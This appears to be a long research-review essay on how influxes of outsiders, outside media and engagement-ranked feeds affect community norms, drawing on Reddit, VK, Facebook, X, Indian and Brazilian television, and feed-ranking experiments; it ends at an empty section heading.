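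The researchers' group, the Community Data Science Collective, writes in a blog post of the same title that the moderators knew a surge was coming. They therefore recruited and trained more people and coordinated the work in a private subreddit. Ordinary members explained the customs to newcomers, reported inappropriate comments and voted down violations.

Interviews can easily miss people who left because they disliked the change, and one successful case isn't enough to identify which preparations mattered. r/NoSleep may also have had an easier time than some of the other defaults. Its active users grew by about 8% in the year after it became a default, compared with 203% at r/DataIsBeautiful. Its moderators also had time to prepare, whereas a post can reach r/popular within hours.

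Attention from outside Reddit can also bring crowds. Activity on r/hongkong rose sharply in 2019, when protests in the city drew worldwide coverage. Kuznetsov and Ismangil (2023), in *Assessing The Impact Of Global Attention On Subreddit Community Practices*, examined 1.3 million of the subreddit's comments from 2010 to early 2023. The 100 most active users accounted for 50.3% of posts in 2018 but only 14.3% in 2019, and their share never rose above 27.7% afterwards. However, they started 64.1% of new threads in 2021, so a small core was again setting many of the topics.

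Before the protests, r/hongkong had general rules, and its moderators often used pinned threads for announcements and meet-ups. Afterwards, it had more specific rules, and the moderators used pinned threads to gather large discussions in one place. Everyday concerns returned in 2022, but politics still dominated.

Some of these changes outlasted the surge in activity, but the outsiders may not have caused them. Hong Kong had also changed, with the pandemic and then a new national security law, and its residents would probably have talked more about politics anyway. The new rules are a clearer sign of pressure from the influx, since they aimed to manage the volume of posts and maintain their quality. Once most commenters are outsiders, a community may need to write down the customs that its regulars learn by watching each other.

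### Moderators, removals and trust

Most of this evidence suggests that moderation helps communities cope with an influx of users, but it doesn't follow that moderators should delete more comments. In Lin and colleagues' data, average scores were about 0.6 points higher in months when moderators deleted more than about 10.4% of comments. The researchers also say that strong moderation kept complaints low, but their estimate was not statistically significant.

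Users can think less of moderators who delete a lot of content. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) found that in most types of community, though not news-sharing ones, a rise of 3 percentage points in removed content was associated with a rise of 9 points in negative language about moderators. Communities with fewer than five posts and comments a day per moderator used 2.5 times as much positive language about their moderators as communities where the load was 20 times heavier. These results support r/NoSleep's approach of recruiting more moderators before an expected influx of users.

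Reddit also offers moderators a tool called Crowd Control, which automatically collapses or filters contributions from people who aren't yet trusted members of the community. If established members stop cooperating because they see so many newcomers defect, hiding the newcomers' comments could protect the norm even if the newcomers keep defecting. But the tool also hides comments from helpful newcomers, some of whom may give up before anyone comes to trust them.

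### Reddit's retreat from a common front page

In December 2025, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the company was moving away from r/popular. In *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*, he argued that the feed showed what the most active users liked rather than what was popular on Reddit. He thought it appealed to hardly anyone and, as the default for new users, gave them the false impression that the site had a single culture. Reddit would stop showing it to new users and remove it from the app's main feeds for people who didn't read it regularly.

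Huffman said that Reddit does best when its communities are distinct, but his main concern was what new users see, and he didn't mention protecting subreddits from crowds. He also announced a limit on moderators that may matter more for subreddits' resilience. From 31 March 2026, nobody would be allowed to moderate more than five communities with over 100,000 weekly visitors, according to The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* (2025). The limit could make moderators more attached to a single community, but large subreddits could also lose some of their most experienced moderators.

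Reddit removed r/all on 2 April 2026, after an experiment that had temporarily taken it out of the apps. Nerdist's *REDDIT Officially Drops r/all from the Platform* reports that the company wanted a simpler and more personalised site, and that r/all was less filtered than r/popular. Many users were furious, mostly because they expected new interests and subreddits to be harder to discover. A feed that sends crowds into communities also helps people find ones they would never have looked for. r/all remains available on the old version of the website.

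Reports about r/popular differ because some outlets described its demotion as a retirement. In April 2026, Nerdist wrote that people could still use it as usual, and Mythos notes that Reddit's help centre still described it as a feed in November. It therefore appears to remain available, although Reddit steers new users towards personalised feeds.

Most recently, on 28 October 2026, Reddit announced that it was splitting the home feed in two. "Following" shows only posts from communities the user has joined, while "For You" also recommends posts from other communities (Oberoi, 2026, *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book*). The app opens on whichever feed the person used last, so neither is the default. Reddit planned to introduce the feeds worldwide over the following weeks.

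### Smaller crowds, or crowds from an unknown source

If a million people open r/popular in an evening, they all see the same posts at the top, and a few subreddits receive most of the visitors. Personalised feeds may spread those people's visits over thousands of subreddits. The total number of outsiders needn't fall, but most communities would receive them in smaller groups.

The visitors would also be a better match for the community. Oberoi gives the example of someone who reads r/Android and sees posts from r/Samsung or r/Apple. This person probably knows how people behave in technology forums and may have something useful to add, but may also go to r/Apple to criticize its members' choice of phone.

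Smaller groups that keep arriving could weaken a community's norms more than one large crowd. Moderators can wait out 12 hours on r/popular, but a steady flow of visitors from recommendations is more like becoming a default subreddit. More of these visitors may also stay. When Reddit tested a personalised "Discover" tab in 2022, one in five people joined at least one new community after using it, according to Android Central's *Reddit's Discover tab will make you lose hours digging through communities*. The experience of the default subreddits suggests that large, well-run communities can absorb such growth, but there is much less evidence about small ones.

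Personalised feeds can also produce sudden crowds. If a system predicts that almost everyone will enjoy a post, it can place that post in millions of feeds within hours, much as r/popular did.

Personalised feeds leave outsiders without a public record of what Reddit is promoting. Chan and colleagues could audit r/popular because everyone saw the same list. To study personalised feeds, researchers have to create simulated accounts or ask users to donate their data, and Reddit has restricted access to the data that earlier studies relied on. A sudden influx of visitors would still be visible in a subreddit's comments, because many people would be commenting there for the first time. But neither moderators nor researchers could easily tell whether a recommendation, a news story or a link on another site had sent them.

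Reddit could settle much of this with its own records. For each subreddit, it could compare how many first-time commenters came before and after the new feeds were introduced, how unevenly they arrived, how many stayed and how many of their comments moderators removed. Chan and colleagues want platforms to give moderators more control over how feeds treat their communities' posts. Reddit could start by telling moderators when it begins recommending one of their community's posts widely, which would give them some of the warning r/NoSleep had.

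## Towns and villages reached by outside media

Economists have studied how outside media affect offline behaviour, which Reddit's records don't cover, by comparing towns and villages that a social network or television channel reached at different times or to different degrees. In Russia, wider use of the social network VK led to more hate crime, but only in cities where nationalism was already strong. In India, television seems to have made women less accepting of wife-beating, and in Brazil it led women to have fewer children. Outside media can change how people behave offline, sometimes in ways that many would welcome. But these studies measure access to a medium, so they can't isolate the effect of a recommendation algorithm.

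### A student network and hate crime in Russian cities

Cities where many people use social media also differ from other cities in other ways, so comparing their crime figures would show little about the effect of social media. *Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) instead uses nearly random variation that arose from VK's history. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 while studying at Saint Petersburg State University. At first people could join only by invitation through a student forum, so most early users were Durov's fellow students. Their friends and relatives soon joined, which gave VK a head start in the students' home cities.

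Suppose two similar cities each sent 20 students to the university, one in Durov's time and the other five years earlier. Only the first should get the head start. The researchers used such differences to estimate VK's effect in 625 cities, excluding Moscow and St Petersburg. The numbers of older and younger students from a city did not predict how widely VK spread there, which supports the method.

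The researchers used data on violent hate crime from 2007 to 2015 collected by SOVA, an independent Russian organisation. They measured earlier nationalism by each city's 2003 vote for Rodina, an openly nationalist party. A 10% rise in the number of VK users increased hate crime by 21.7% in the cities where Rodina had done best, but the effect was close to zero where it had done worst. There was no consistent effect across all cities.

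The exact size of the effect is uncertain because students' home cities predicted VK use less strongly than the method ideally requires. Social media might also have brought more crimes to SOVA's attention. This reporting bias should be greatest in small cities with few journalists, but excluding small cities made the estimates larger, though less precise.

The increase was especially clear for crimes with several attackers. Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that VK helped hostile people in the same city find each other and also led others to share their views. This complicates the case for restoring local ties. Someone who would join an attack only if two others did might never meet them offline, because few people advertise such views. If the three meet through the network, they form a small local group that can carry out the attack.

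### More hostility, but no more openness about it

People may hide their hostility from an interviewer, so in 2018 the researchers surveyed 4,447 people in 124 cities with a list experiment. About half the respondents saw four harmless statements and reported only how many they agreed with. The rest did the same with those four statements plus a fifth: "I feel annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities." The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the fifth statement, without revealing who they are. That estimate was 38%, compared with 33% who agreed when asked directly.

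A 10% rise in VK users increased the hidden measure of hostility by 9.5 percentage points. At that rate, doubling the number of users would add about 66 points, which would put a city that starts at 38% above 100%. The researchers could rule out a zero effect with 90% confidence, a looser standard than the usual 95%. The survey is therefore better evidence that VK increased hostility than of the size of the increase.

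Bursztyn and colleagues found that the hidden measure of hostility rose by 9.5 points, but agreement with the direct question did not rise significantly. If hostile people had remained equally willing to admit their views, agreement should have risen from 33% to about 41%. They suggest that social media creates more people with extreme views on both sides, so anyone who voices hostility faces more people who strongly object. The norm against voicing hostility seems to have survived, or even grown stronger, while VK was increasing violence in nationalist cities. Public statements can therefore be a poor guide to whether a community is becoming more tolerant.

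### Facebook outages and attacks on refugees

In Germany, the right-wing party Alternative für Deutschland built a large following on Facebook. Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the flames of hate*, found that anti-refugee sentiment on the platform predicted more attacks on refugees in municipalities with high social media use than in similar municipalities with lower use.

A news event could cause both the posts and the attacks, so Müller and Schwarz examined major Facebook and internet outages. If Facebook helps to cause the attacks, the pattern should weaken when people can't use it, even though the news continues. The 2018 version of *Fanning the Flames of Hate* reported that outages removed the relationship entirely. Facebook outages are the more informative test, since an internet outage also cuts people off from news sites and other ways of contacting each other. Another early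 version of the paper found no relationship between the attacks and posts on subjects other than refugees.

The measure of exposure is crude, because a municipality's level of social media use doesn't show whether the attackers had read the posts. Places with heavy use might also have more young men, for instance, who might react more strongly to the same news. The outages partly address this second problem, because an outage doesn't change who lives in a place.

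Bursztyn and colleagues caution that posts may affect when attacks happen without affecting how many there are. Someone who would have attacked a refugee on Saturday might do so on Tuesday after reading an angry post. Daily figures would then show an effect even though the total stayed the same, and an outage might postpone an attack rather than prevent it. Their study is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares totals over nine years.

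Müller and Schwarz (2023), in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They used Twitter's early spread among attendees of the 2007 South by Southwest festival to explain why some counties later had more users. Counties with higher Twitter use had a larger rise in anti-Muslim hate crime after the 2016 presidential primaries. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, the effect of Donald Trump's tweets was concentrated in places that already had nationalist groups, much as in Russia.

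The content people see matters as well as how many of them are online. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research finding that hate crime fell after a German law required large platforms to remove hateful posts. *Smartphones and attitudes to intimate partner violence* (Gillanders, 2024) cites research finding that West German television made people born in the former East Germany less xenophobic and reduced hate crimes against refugees.

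### Cable television in Indian villages

In the Russian and German studies, outside influence made some people's behaviour worse by most people's standards. Jensen and Oster (2009), in *The Power of TV*, studied a change that many would welcome. They followed people in 180 rural Indian villages from 2001 to 2003, when 21 of the villages got cable television for the first time. They compared the same women before and after cable arrived, and with women elsewhere over the same years, which let them separate its effect from fixed differences between villages.

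Jensen and Oster found that after cable television arrived, women were less likely to say it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife, and less likely to want their next child to be a boy. Women also reported more say in household decisions and had fewer children, and more young girls enrolled in school. These changes appeared within the year that cable arrived, which is surprisingly fast for attitudes that researchers often regard as deeply rooted.

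Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis and could reproduce most of it, but they found several problems. Cable had essentially no effect on women with no education, who made up 53.8% of the sample. The original paper also misdescribed one of the six questions about beating, saying it was about a wife whose family had not provided the expected jewellery or money. Interviewers had asked about a wife who misused household money, and about 80% of women in Tamil Nadu accepted beating in that case. In a national survey that asked the question as the paper described it, 3.1% of women in Tamil Nadu accepted beating.

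Answers to the misdescribed question changed more than any others after cable arrived. Excluding that question made the overall effect on attitudes to beating smaller and only marginally significant. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also found no effect on a stricter measure, which counted only women who rejected beating in every situation. This measure does not count partial changes, such as a woman going from accepting beating in four situations to accepting it in two, which Jensen and Oster's measure does count.

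In the World Bank's *How scientific are scientific replications?*, the economist Berk Özler criticised an earlier version of the replication for trying so many analyses that some were bound to give weaker results. He quotes Jensen and Oster's reply that only one of 18 ways of building the index made the effect statistically insignificant. This is a good answer to the claim that the main result is fragile, but it doesn't explain why cable had so little effect on uneducated women. The replication's point about sample size also applies here, because a study with only 21 newly connected villages could easily miss a modest effect in one group.

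Women may also have learned from television what educated city people like to hear. If so, they might have given interviewers different answers without changing their minds. The Russian survey used a list experiment to avoid this kind of problem, but the Indian survey used direct questions.

### Childless heroines on Brazilian television

Births are harder to misreport than attitudes. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, studied births as the television network Globo spread across Brazil. Its evening soap operas, called novelas, drew huge audiences from every social class. In 115 novelas shown between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children, and another 21% had only one. In 1970, the average Brazilian woman could expect to have about six children.

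Of the 3,659 areas in the study, four received Globo in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Governments gave out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which makes it less likely that Globo simply expanded into areas where births were already falling. Within an area, Globo's arrival reduced a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, or 6% of the average, about the same effect as two more years of education. Births did not change significantly among women under 25, but fell by 8% among those aged 25 to 34 and 11% among those aged 35 to 44. Women seem to have started families at the usual age and stopped having children sooner.

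If a woman's chance of giving birth is 0.6 percentage points lower in each of the 35 years from age 15 to 49, she will have about 0.2 fewer children on average. Brazil's fertility rate fell by 2.9 children per woman between 1970 and 1991. By this rough calculation, Globo could explain only about 7% of the fall, even if it had reached everyone.

Researchers studying television can mistake an existing trend for an effect. The economist David Jaeger and colleagues reanalyzed a well-known finding that the American reality show *16 and Pregnant* reduced teenage births. The finding disappeared when they allowed for differences in local trends, and a similar "effect" appeared long before the show began. La Ferrara and colleagues checked for this problem in Brazil by examining births in the ten years before Globo arrived in each area. They found that births had not begun to fall ahead of the general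 trend.

They also offer evidence that the novelas themselves mattered, not just having a television. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after characters in that year's novelas. A rival network that relied on shows from Mexico and the United States had no significant effect on births, and Globo's effect was strongest among women close in age to the heroines. Viewers seem more likely to follow the conduct of strangers on screen when they can imagine living the same life. The comparison with the rival network is less certain, however, because that network may have reached many areas after Globo had already changed people's behaviour.

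In the Brazilian television study, the effect was strongest among poorer and less educated women, while in the Indian study uneducated women barely responded. Brazilian novelas used everyday language and familiar settings, which may have helped poorer viewers relate to them.

### Places that have recently come online

Mobile internet has since reached many places that got television late or not at all. García-Hombrados, Pérez-Parra and Ciacci (2025) studied its effect on female genital mutilation in Nigeria, where many communities practise it because they believe it discourages sex outside marriage. Fast internet reduced both the practice and support for it. The internet weakened the stigma around premarital sex, so parents had less reason to have their daughters cut. Online campaigns against mutilation did not seem to be the reason people changed their minds.

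A norm can weaken even if nobody sees strangers break it or hears them criticise it. If a rule exists mainly to uphold another, it can collapse when outside content weakens that other rule. Researchers who look only for posts about a particular norm may therefore miss much of a feed's influence on it.

*3G Internet, Intimate Partner Violence, and Women's Empowerment* also studies Nigeria, combining two rounds of a national household survey with maps of mobile coverage. As 3G spread, women reported less emotional and physical violence from their partners and more say at home. According to the paper, the internet can also reinforce stereotypes and provoke a backlash, so the result may not hold in other countries.

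Satellite internet has changed access even faster, but there is less evidence about its effects on norms. *What we can learn from broadband in the remote north* describes surveys in a Dene community in Canada before and after the satellite service Starlink arrived. The share of surveyed households with home internet rose from 30% to nearly three-quarters in about a year. Residents had expected to use it for education, healthcare and work, but use shifted towards entertainment, social media and politics. The surveys show that outside content can quickly take up more of people's time than they expected, but they don't show whether people treat one another differently.

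### Television, access and ranking

A television channel has no recommendation algorithm, so it shows everyone the same programme, and viewers know their neighbours are watching it too. This may make television unusually good at changing norms. In the colour-choosing game run by Andreoni and colleagues, most groups gave up a convention once they learned together what everyone preferred. A village that watches the same novela can discuss it the next morning and discover how many people sympathise with the heroine. A personalised feed may show each villager something different, so that each changes their mind without knowing others have. But a feed can also find the clip that appeals most to each person. The television studies could therefore overstate or understate the effect of a feed.

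VK and Facebook connected people to strangers, but the studies compare heavier and lighter use of a whole platform, which includes groups, private messages and friend lists as well as a feed. An outage shuts all of these down together. If VK increased hate crime mainly because hostile people met in its groups, changing how it ordered posts would have done little to prevent it. To measure the effect of ranking, researchers have to change the feed without changing people's access to the platform.

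None of these studies tests whether clustering protects a norm, either. That would require comparing close-knit towns with loosely connected ones that received the same outside content. Earlier nationalism mattered in Russia, but it doesn't measure clustering, since two equally nationalist cities could have very different networks.

### Whose norms deserve protection

A platform that shielded every town from outside influence might have prevented some attacks on minorities, but it might also have helped preserve wife-beating and genital mutilation. Someone therefore has to judge which norms are worth protecting.

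The Indian survey shows a weakness in leaving the decision to a majority of members. Many of the women who said that a husband could beat his wife were wives themselves. They may have sincerely believed it, or they may have seen few alternatives and feared what would happen if they objected. Outsiders who dismiss such answers risk claiming to know these women's interests better than the women themselves do. But if acceptance of beating falls soon after women see other ways of living, that is some reason to doubt that they ever accepted it freely.

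Some of the people a norm affects have no say in it. Girls at risk of genital mutilation are often too young to be asked, and refugees in a German town may know hardly anyone there. Even if the other residents are close-knit, their agreement can't justify harming people who were never part of it.

The case for protecting a community's norms from outside influence also depends on how easily dissenters can leave. Someone who dislikes a repair forum's rules can quickly join another forum, so those who stay have to some extent accepted the rules. But a young woman may have to give up her home, income and family to escape her village's rules. The case is therefore much stronger for a forum than for a village, even if both have the same clustering coefficient.

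List experiments could reveal dissent that people are afraid to express, but only in large samples. If researchers split 40 villagers into two groups and answers typically vary by about one statement, the estimate could easily be wrong by 30 percentage points. In a small community, researchers would have to rely on confidential interviews instead.

Members can also disagree about whether they want outside media. The Star's *The Internet's final frontier* (2024) describes a meeting of the Marubo, an Indigenous people in the Brazilian Amazon, after Starlink arrived. Teenagers scrolled through Instagram and men watched football on a phone while the group's first female leader was speaking. But according to the advocacy site Human Progress, the Marubo had themselves worked for years to get connected. They had already installed radios and were trying to get television, and many regularly travelled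 to a nearby town where they could use the internet.

If outsiders cut the internet connection to protect Marubo customs, they would overrule the Marubo who wanted it. Community members who object to the phones could instead ask for a rule against using them at meetings, and teenagers could argue against that rule.

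## Experiments on feed ranking and perceived norms

Several research teams have tested ranking by reordering some people's feeds without taking anyone off the platform. Their trials and audits show that engagement ranking selects angrier and more hostile posts than a chronological feed. In one trial, a week with far fewer hostile posts made people feel slightly warmer towards the opposing political party. Effects on people's own conduct were mostly too small to detect, apart from changes in whom they follow. But these studies measured feelings and opinions, not what people think is normal in their own community. The trials also changed the feeds of scattered individuals, so they could easily miss a change that spreads through a whole community.

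### How a feed could change what seems normal

Conditional cooperators respond to what they believe others do, and a ranked feed gives them a biased sample of it. Suppose that a share q of all posts is hostile, that each post comes from a different person, and that ranking makes a hostile post r times as likely to appear as any other. Then:

hostile share of the feed = (r × q) ÷ (r × q + 1 − q)

If 5% of posts are hostile and r is 5, hostile posts fill about 21% of the feed. A reader who stays polite as long as at least 80% of the people they observe are polite would stay polite if they saw every post, because 95% of posters are polite. In the feed, only about 79% appear polite, so the reader stops being polite. If enough readers do the same to raise the true share of hostile posts to 10%, the feed's share rises to about 36%, which may lead readers who stayed polite at 21% to stop too.

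People who post also learn what gets attention. Someone with no wish to quarrel may notice that their angry posts get replies and their helpful ones don't, and write more angry posts. The mix of posts then becomes angrier even if no reader has misjudged the community's norms.

The process stalls if readers correct for the bias. People who read about house fires in the newspaper still know that most houses don't burn down. A reader who knew r could work back from 21% to 5%. Readers don't know r, but they may still make a rough correction. Chan and colleagues found that a higher position on r/popular attracted readers without making a post seem more trustworthy, so a prominent position may not suggest approval either.

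### Outrage that people misread and learn

The psychologist Jay Van Bavel argues in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026) that a small number of extreme voices dominate social media and mislead everyone else about public opinion. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested for a related error in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023). They asked people who had posted on Twitter how outraged they felt, then asked other people to judge the same posts. The observers thought the posters were more outraged than the posters reported, especially if the observers relied heavily on social media for political news. In further experiments, people who overestimated individuals' outrage also overestimated the whole group's and thought hostile communication was more normal in the group.

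This is the most direct evidence on perceived norms, although some authors may have understated their anger. It also suggests that ranking is only part of the problem, because people who read too much anger into individual posts will misjudge a group even when a feed shows them every post in chronological order.

In an earlier study, *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady and colleagues found that Twitter users were more likely to express outrage after their previous outrage had been rewarded with likes and shares. Users also adjusted to how much outrage was usual in their network. The rewards made less difference in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common. Hiding the number of likes might therefore do little in a community where outrage is already the norm.

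In Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*, Brady explains why such posts hold people's attention. People are inclined to learn from information that is prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional, which he and his colleagues shorten to PRIME. This inclination was useful for most of human history, because successful people were worth copying and a group that noticed when someone broke its rules could punish them and keep cooperating. But engagement ranking shows people far more of this information than they would otherwise see, and prestige is easy to fake online. People may then think that political groups are more sharply divided than they are.

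More outrage may not weaken norms, though. Readers of a post condemning a man who jumped a queue learn that people jump queues, which may weaken the norm, but also that other people mind, which may strengthen it. A similar effect could explain why, in the Russian survey, wider use of VK increased hidden hostility without making people more willing to admit it.

In the opinion essay *We Lived in a Society* (2022), the political scientist Kevin Munger similarly argues that a post with 10,000 reshares telling people to stay at home during a pandemic also leads readers to infer that many others agree and will disapprove of anyone who goes out. A feed might therefore bring an outside norm into a community as well as weaken the community's own. The outside norm has the advantage of numbers. If 1% of a million viewers endorse a post, it has 10,000 endorsements, while a post on a forum with 300 regulars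 can get at most 300 from them.

### Posting for an audience

Much of this research examines how content affects the people who see it, but *The cultural ecology of social media* (Acerbi, 2026) focuses on what people hope to gain by posting it. Some want to look competent or vigilant, some to show which side they are on, and others to join in. On this view, outrage spreads largely because it is useful to the people who express it, and it can spread without readers making one another outraged.

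Acerbi cites research on the BBC's website, where readers shared articles on science and social welfare most but read articles on accidents and disasters most. Sharing is therefore a poor guide to people's interests. People also change what they share. In a study of statuses that Facebook users copied by hand between 2009 and 2011, 11% of copies on average differed from the original, and some changes turned a political slogan into a joke or an argument for the other side.

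If people post to impress an audience, a feed can change what they post by changing who the audience is. Acerbi argues that feeds built on personal ties reward posts that suit local norms, while feeds built on predicted engagement reward broad appeal. A member of a repair forum who writes for the regulars will give the model number and say which part failed, but might film the machine catching fire if the audience were a million strangers. The forum's norm of giving useful details could weaken this way even if members knew exactly how many people still followed it.

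But local audiences can survive on a platform that ranks by engagement. According to research that Acerbi cites, positive updates and professional achievements did better than confrontational posts among archaeologists on X.

Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by telling members how common hostile posts are. This should reduce hostility if people are hostile because they overestimate how many others are, but make little difference if they are hostile because it wins them allies, as long as those allies still approve. Each explanation could be true of different people in the same forum.

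### Two trials during the 2020 election

The best-known trials of feed ranking took place on Meta's platforms around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, compared the usual ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with feeds that put the newest posts first. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the researchers recruited users through invitations at the top of their feeds and randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds.

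CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* reports that the chronological feed showed Facebook users less uncivil content. On both platforms, it showed users more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Three months of using the chronological feed did not measurably change users' political attitudes.

In the other trial, researchers removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. IDDP's *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that these users saw much less political news, clicked and reacted less, and knew less about the news. CITAP adds that their political attitudes and polarisation did not change significantly. The trial provides little evidence about local ties, because a reshare brings in outside content through someone the reader has chosen to follow. Removing reshares therefore removes both some outside influence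 and some contact with friends.

The chronological feed was also an awkward comparison. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* points out that such a feed doesn't limit people who post constantly, and that Facebook's mix of posts from Pages, groups and friends makes sense only when ranked. Users shown the chronological feed liked the content less and spent much less time on the platform. The trial therefore compared engagement ranking with a feed that few people would choose. This comparison is relevant to laws that would make chronological feeds the default, but it doesn't show what a better ranking could do.

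### What engagement ranking selects

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

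The table gives the difference between ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings of chronological tweets varied.

| What participants rated | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Ranked political tweets were also 0.24 standard deviations more hostile towards the reader's political opponents or allies. The audit examined what the algorithm selected at one moment, so it can't show whether anyone's view of normal conduct changed.

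Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the tweets that each participant said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. If people take their norms mainly from their own group, such a feed would be more pleasant to read but wouldn't make their group look more civil. The simulated feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a larger pool might give a better result.

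Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared people's feeds with their values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), they surveyed 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and collected their feeds with a browser extension. They used a standard scale of 19 values, ranging from humility to hedonism. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values, but posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them.

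Replies seem to explain much of the conflict. People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with, but often replied to what they didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet the algorithm appeared to learn a lot from them. If, for example, a reply counted five times as much as any other interaction, replies would supply about 27% of the total weight. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) says that platforms mistake angry engagement for a desire to see more of the same. The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that replying caused the mismatch.

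X has since changed this part of its system. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote on X that in July 2026 the company had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for friends' posts, and that this cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. 404 Media reports the claim without supporting data. If the claim is right, a platform can greatly reduce provocation from strangers by favouring posts from people the user knows, while still ranking by engagement.

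A feed can also depart from people's values without provoking them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that engagement-ranked feeds prioritized individualistic values. When participants set up feeds around the values they wanted to see, the new order was uncorrelated with the original. A community that relies on unrewarded work from its members, such as reporting a fix, might have reason to worry about this, but the study's finding describes what feeds contain, not how members respond.

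### A week with fewer hostile posts

To find out how hostile posts affect readers, researchers have to vary how many of these posts readers see. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this without X's help in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users installed a browser extension that reordered their "For You" feed as it loaded. A language model marked a political post as hostile if the post expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and general distrust of other people. Such posts made up about 10.6% of what participants saw.

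The trial lasted ten days. After three days with no changes, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91%. For others, it added hostile posts that agreed with their politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants answered short questions inside the feed and a longer survey the day after the trial.

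| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked afterwards | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects on emotions had faded by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years' growth in American partisan hostility, but it is only about two points out of 100. Most participants (74%) didn't notice the extension affecting their experience, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

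Adding about 11 hostile posts a day changed people's feelings about their opponents roughly as much as demoting 85. The margins of error are wide, though, so the true effects of the two treatments could differ a good deal. The added posts came from the reader's own side, so they may have worked partly by suggesting that people like the reader talk this way. The survey asked how people felt about their opponents, whereas a direct test of perceived norms would have asked how many people on their own side they thought were hostile and whether others would mind such hostility.

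The trial found no statistically significant difference between participants and the control groups in how much they posted, replied, liked or reshared. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that any effect on engagement would be small, which seems too confident for reshares. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in their control group. Because even this doubling wasn't statistically significant, the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect on resharing. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, however, reports that people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. These counts don't show whether participants' own posts became ruder.

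### Seven weeks on a different feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial with X's own feeds. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on either the "For You" or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some had to switch feeds and others kept the one they already used, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

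About 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched also became more conservative on several political questions, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. At the end, 11.7% of them followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed.

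The much larger group who started on the algorithmic feed showed no significant change when they left it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm, so those accounts still appear in their chronological feed. In the group that turned the algorithm on, the chronological feed came to contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it did for people who had never switched.

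The trial provides experimental evidence that a ranked feed can change whom people follow, and that they keep following the new accounts after they stop using the feed. That persistence would also explain why the 2020 trials found so little, since their participants had already been using ranked feeds. However, people who choose a chronological feed may react differently from others. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones such as a strong wish for control. They also didn't measure whether people paid less attention to old contacts, so the trial doesn't show that local ties weakened.

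The median post also had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed, compared with 40 in the chronological one. If Munger is right that readers treat like counts as a sign of approval, the algorithm makes strangers' standards look much better supported than those of the people a user follows. But participants in the trial did not report how common or acceptable they thought any conduct was, and neither switch affected how warmly they felt towards their own party compared with the other one.

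### Whether small effects settle the matter

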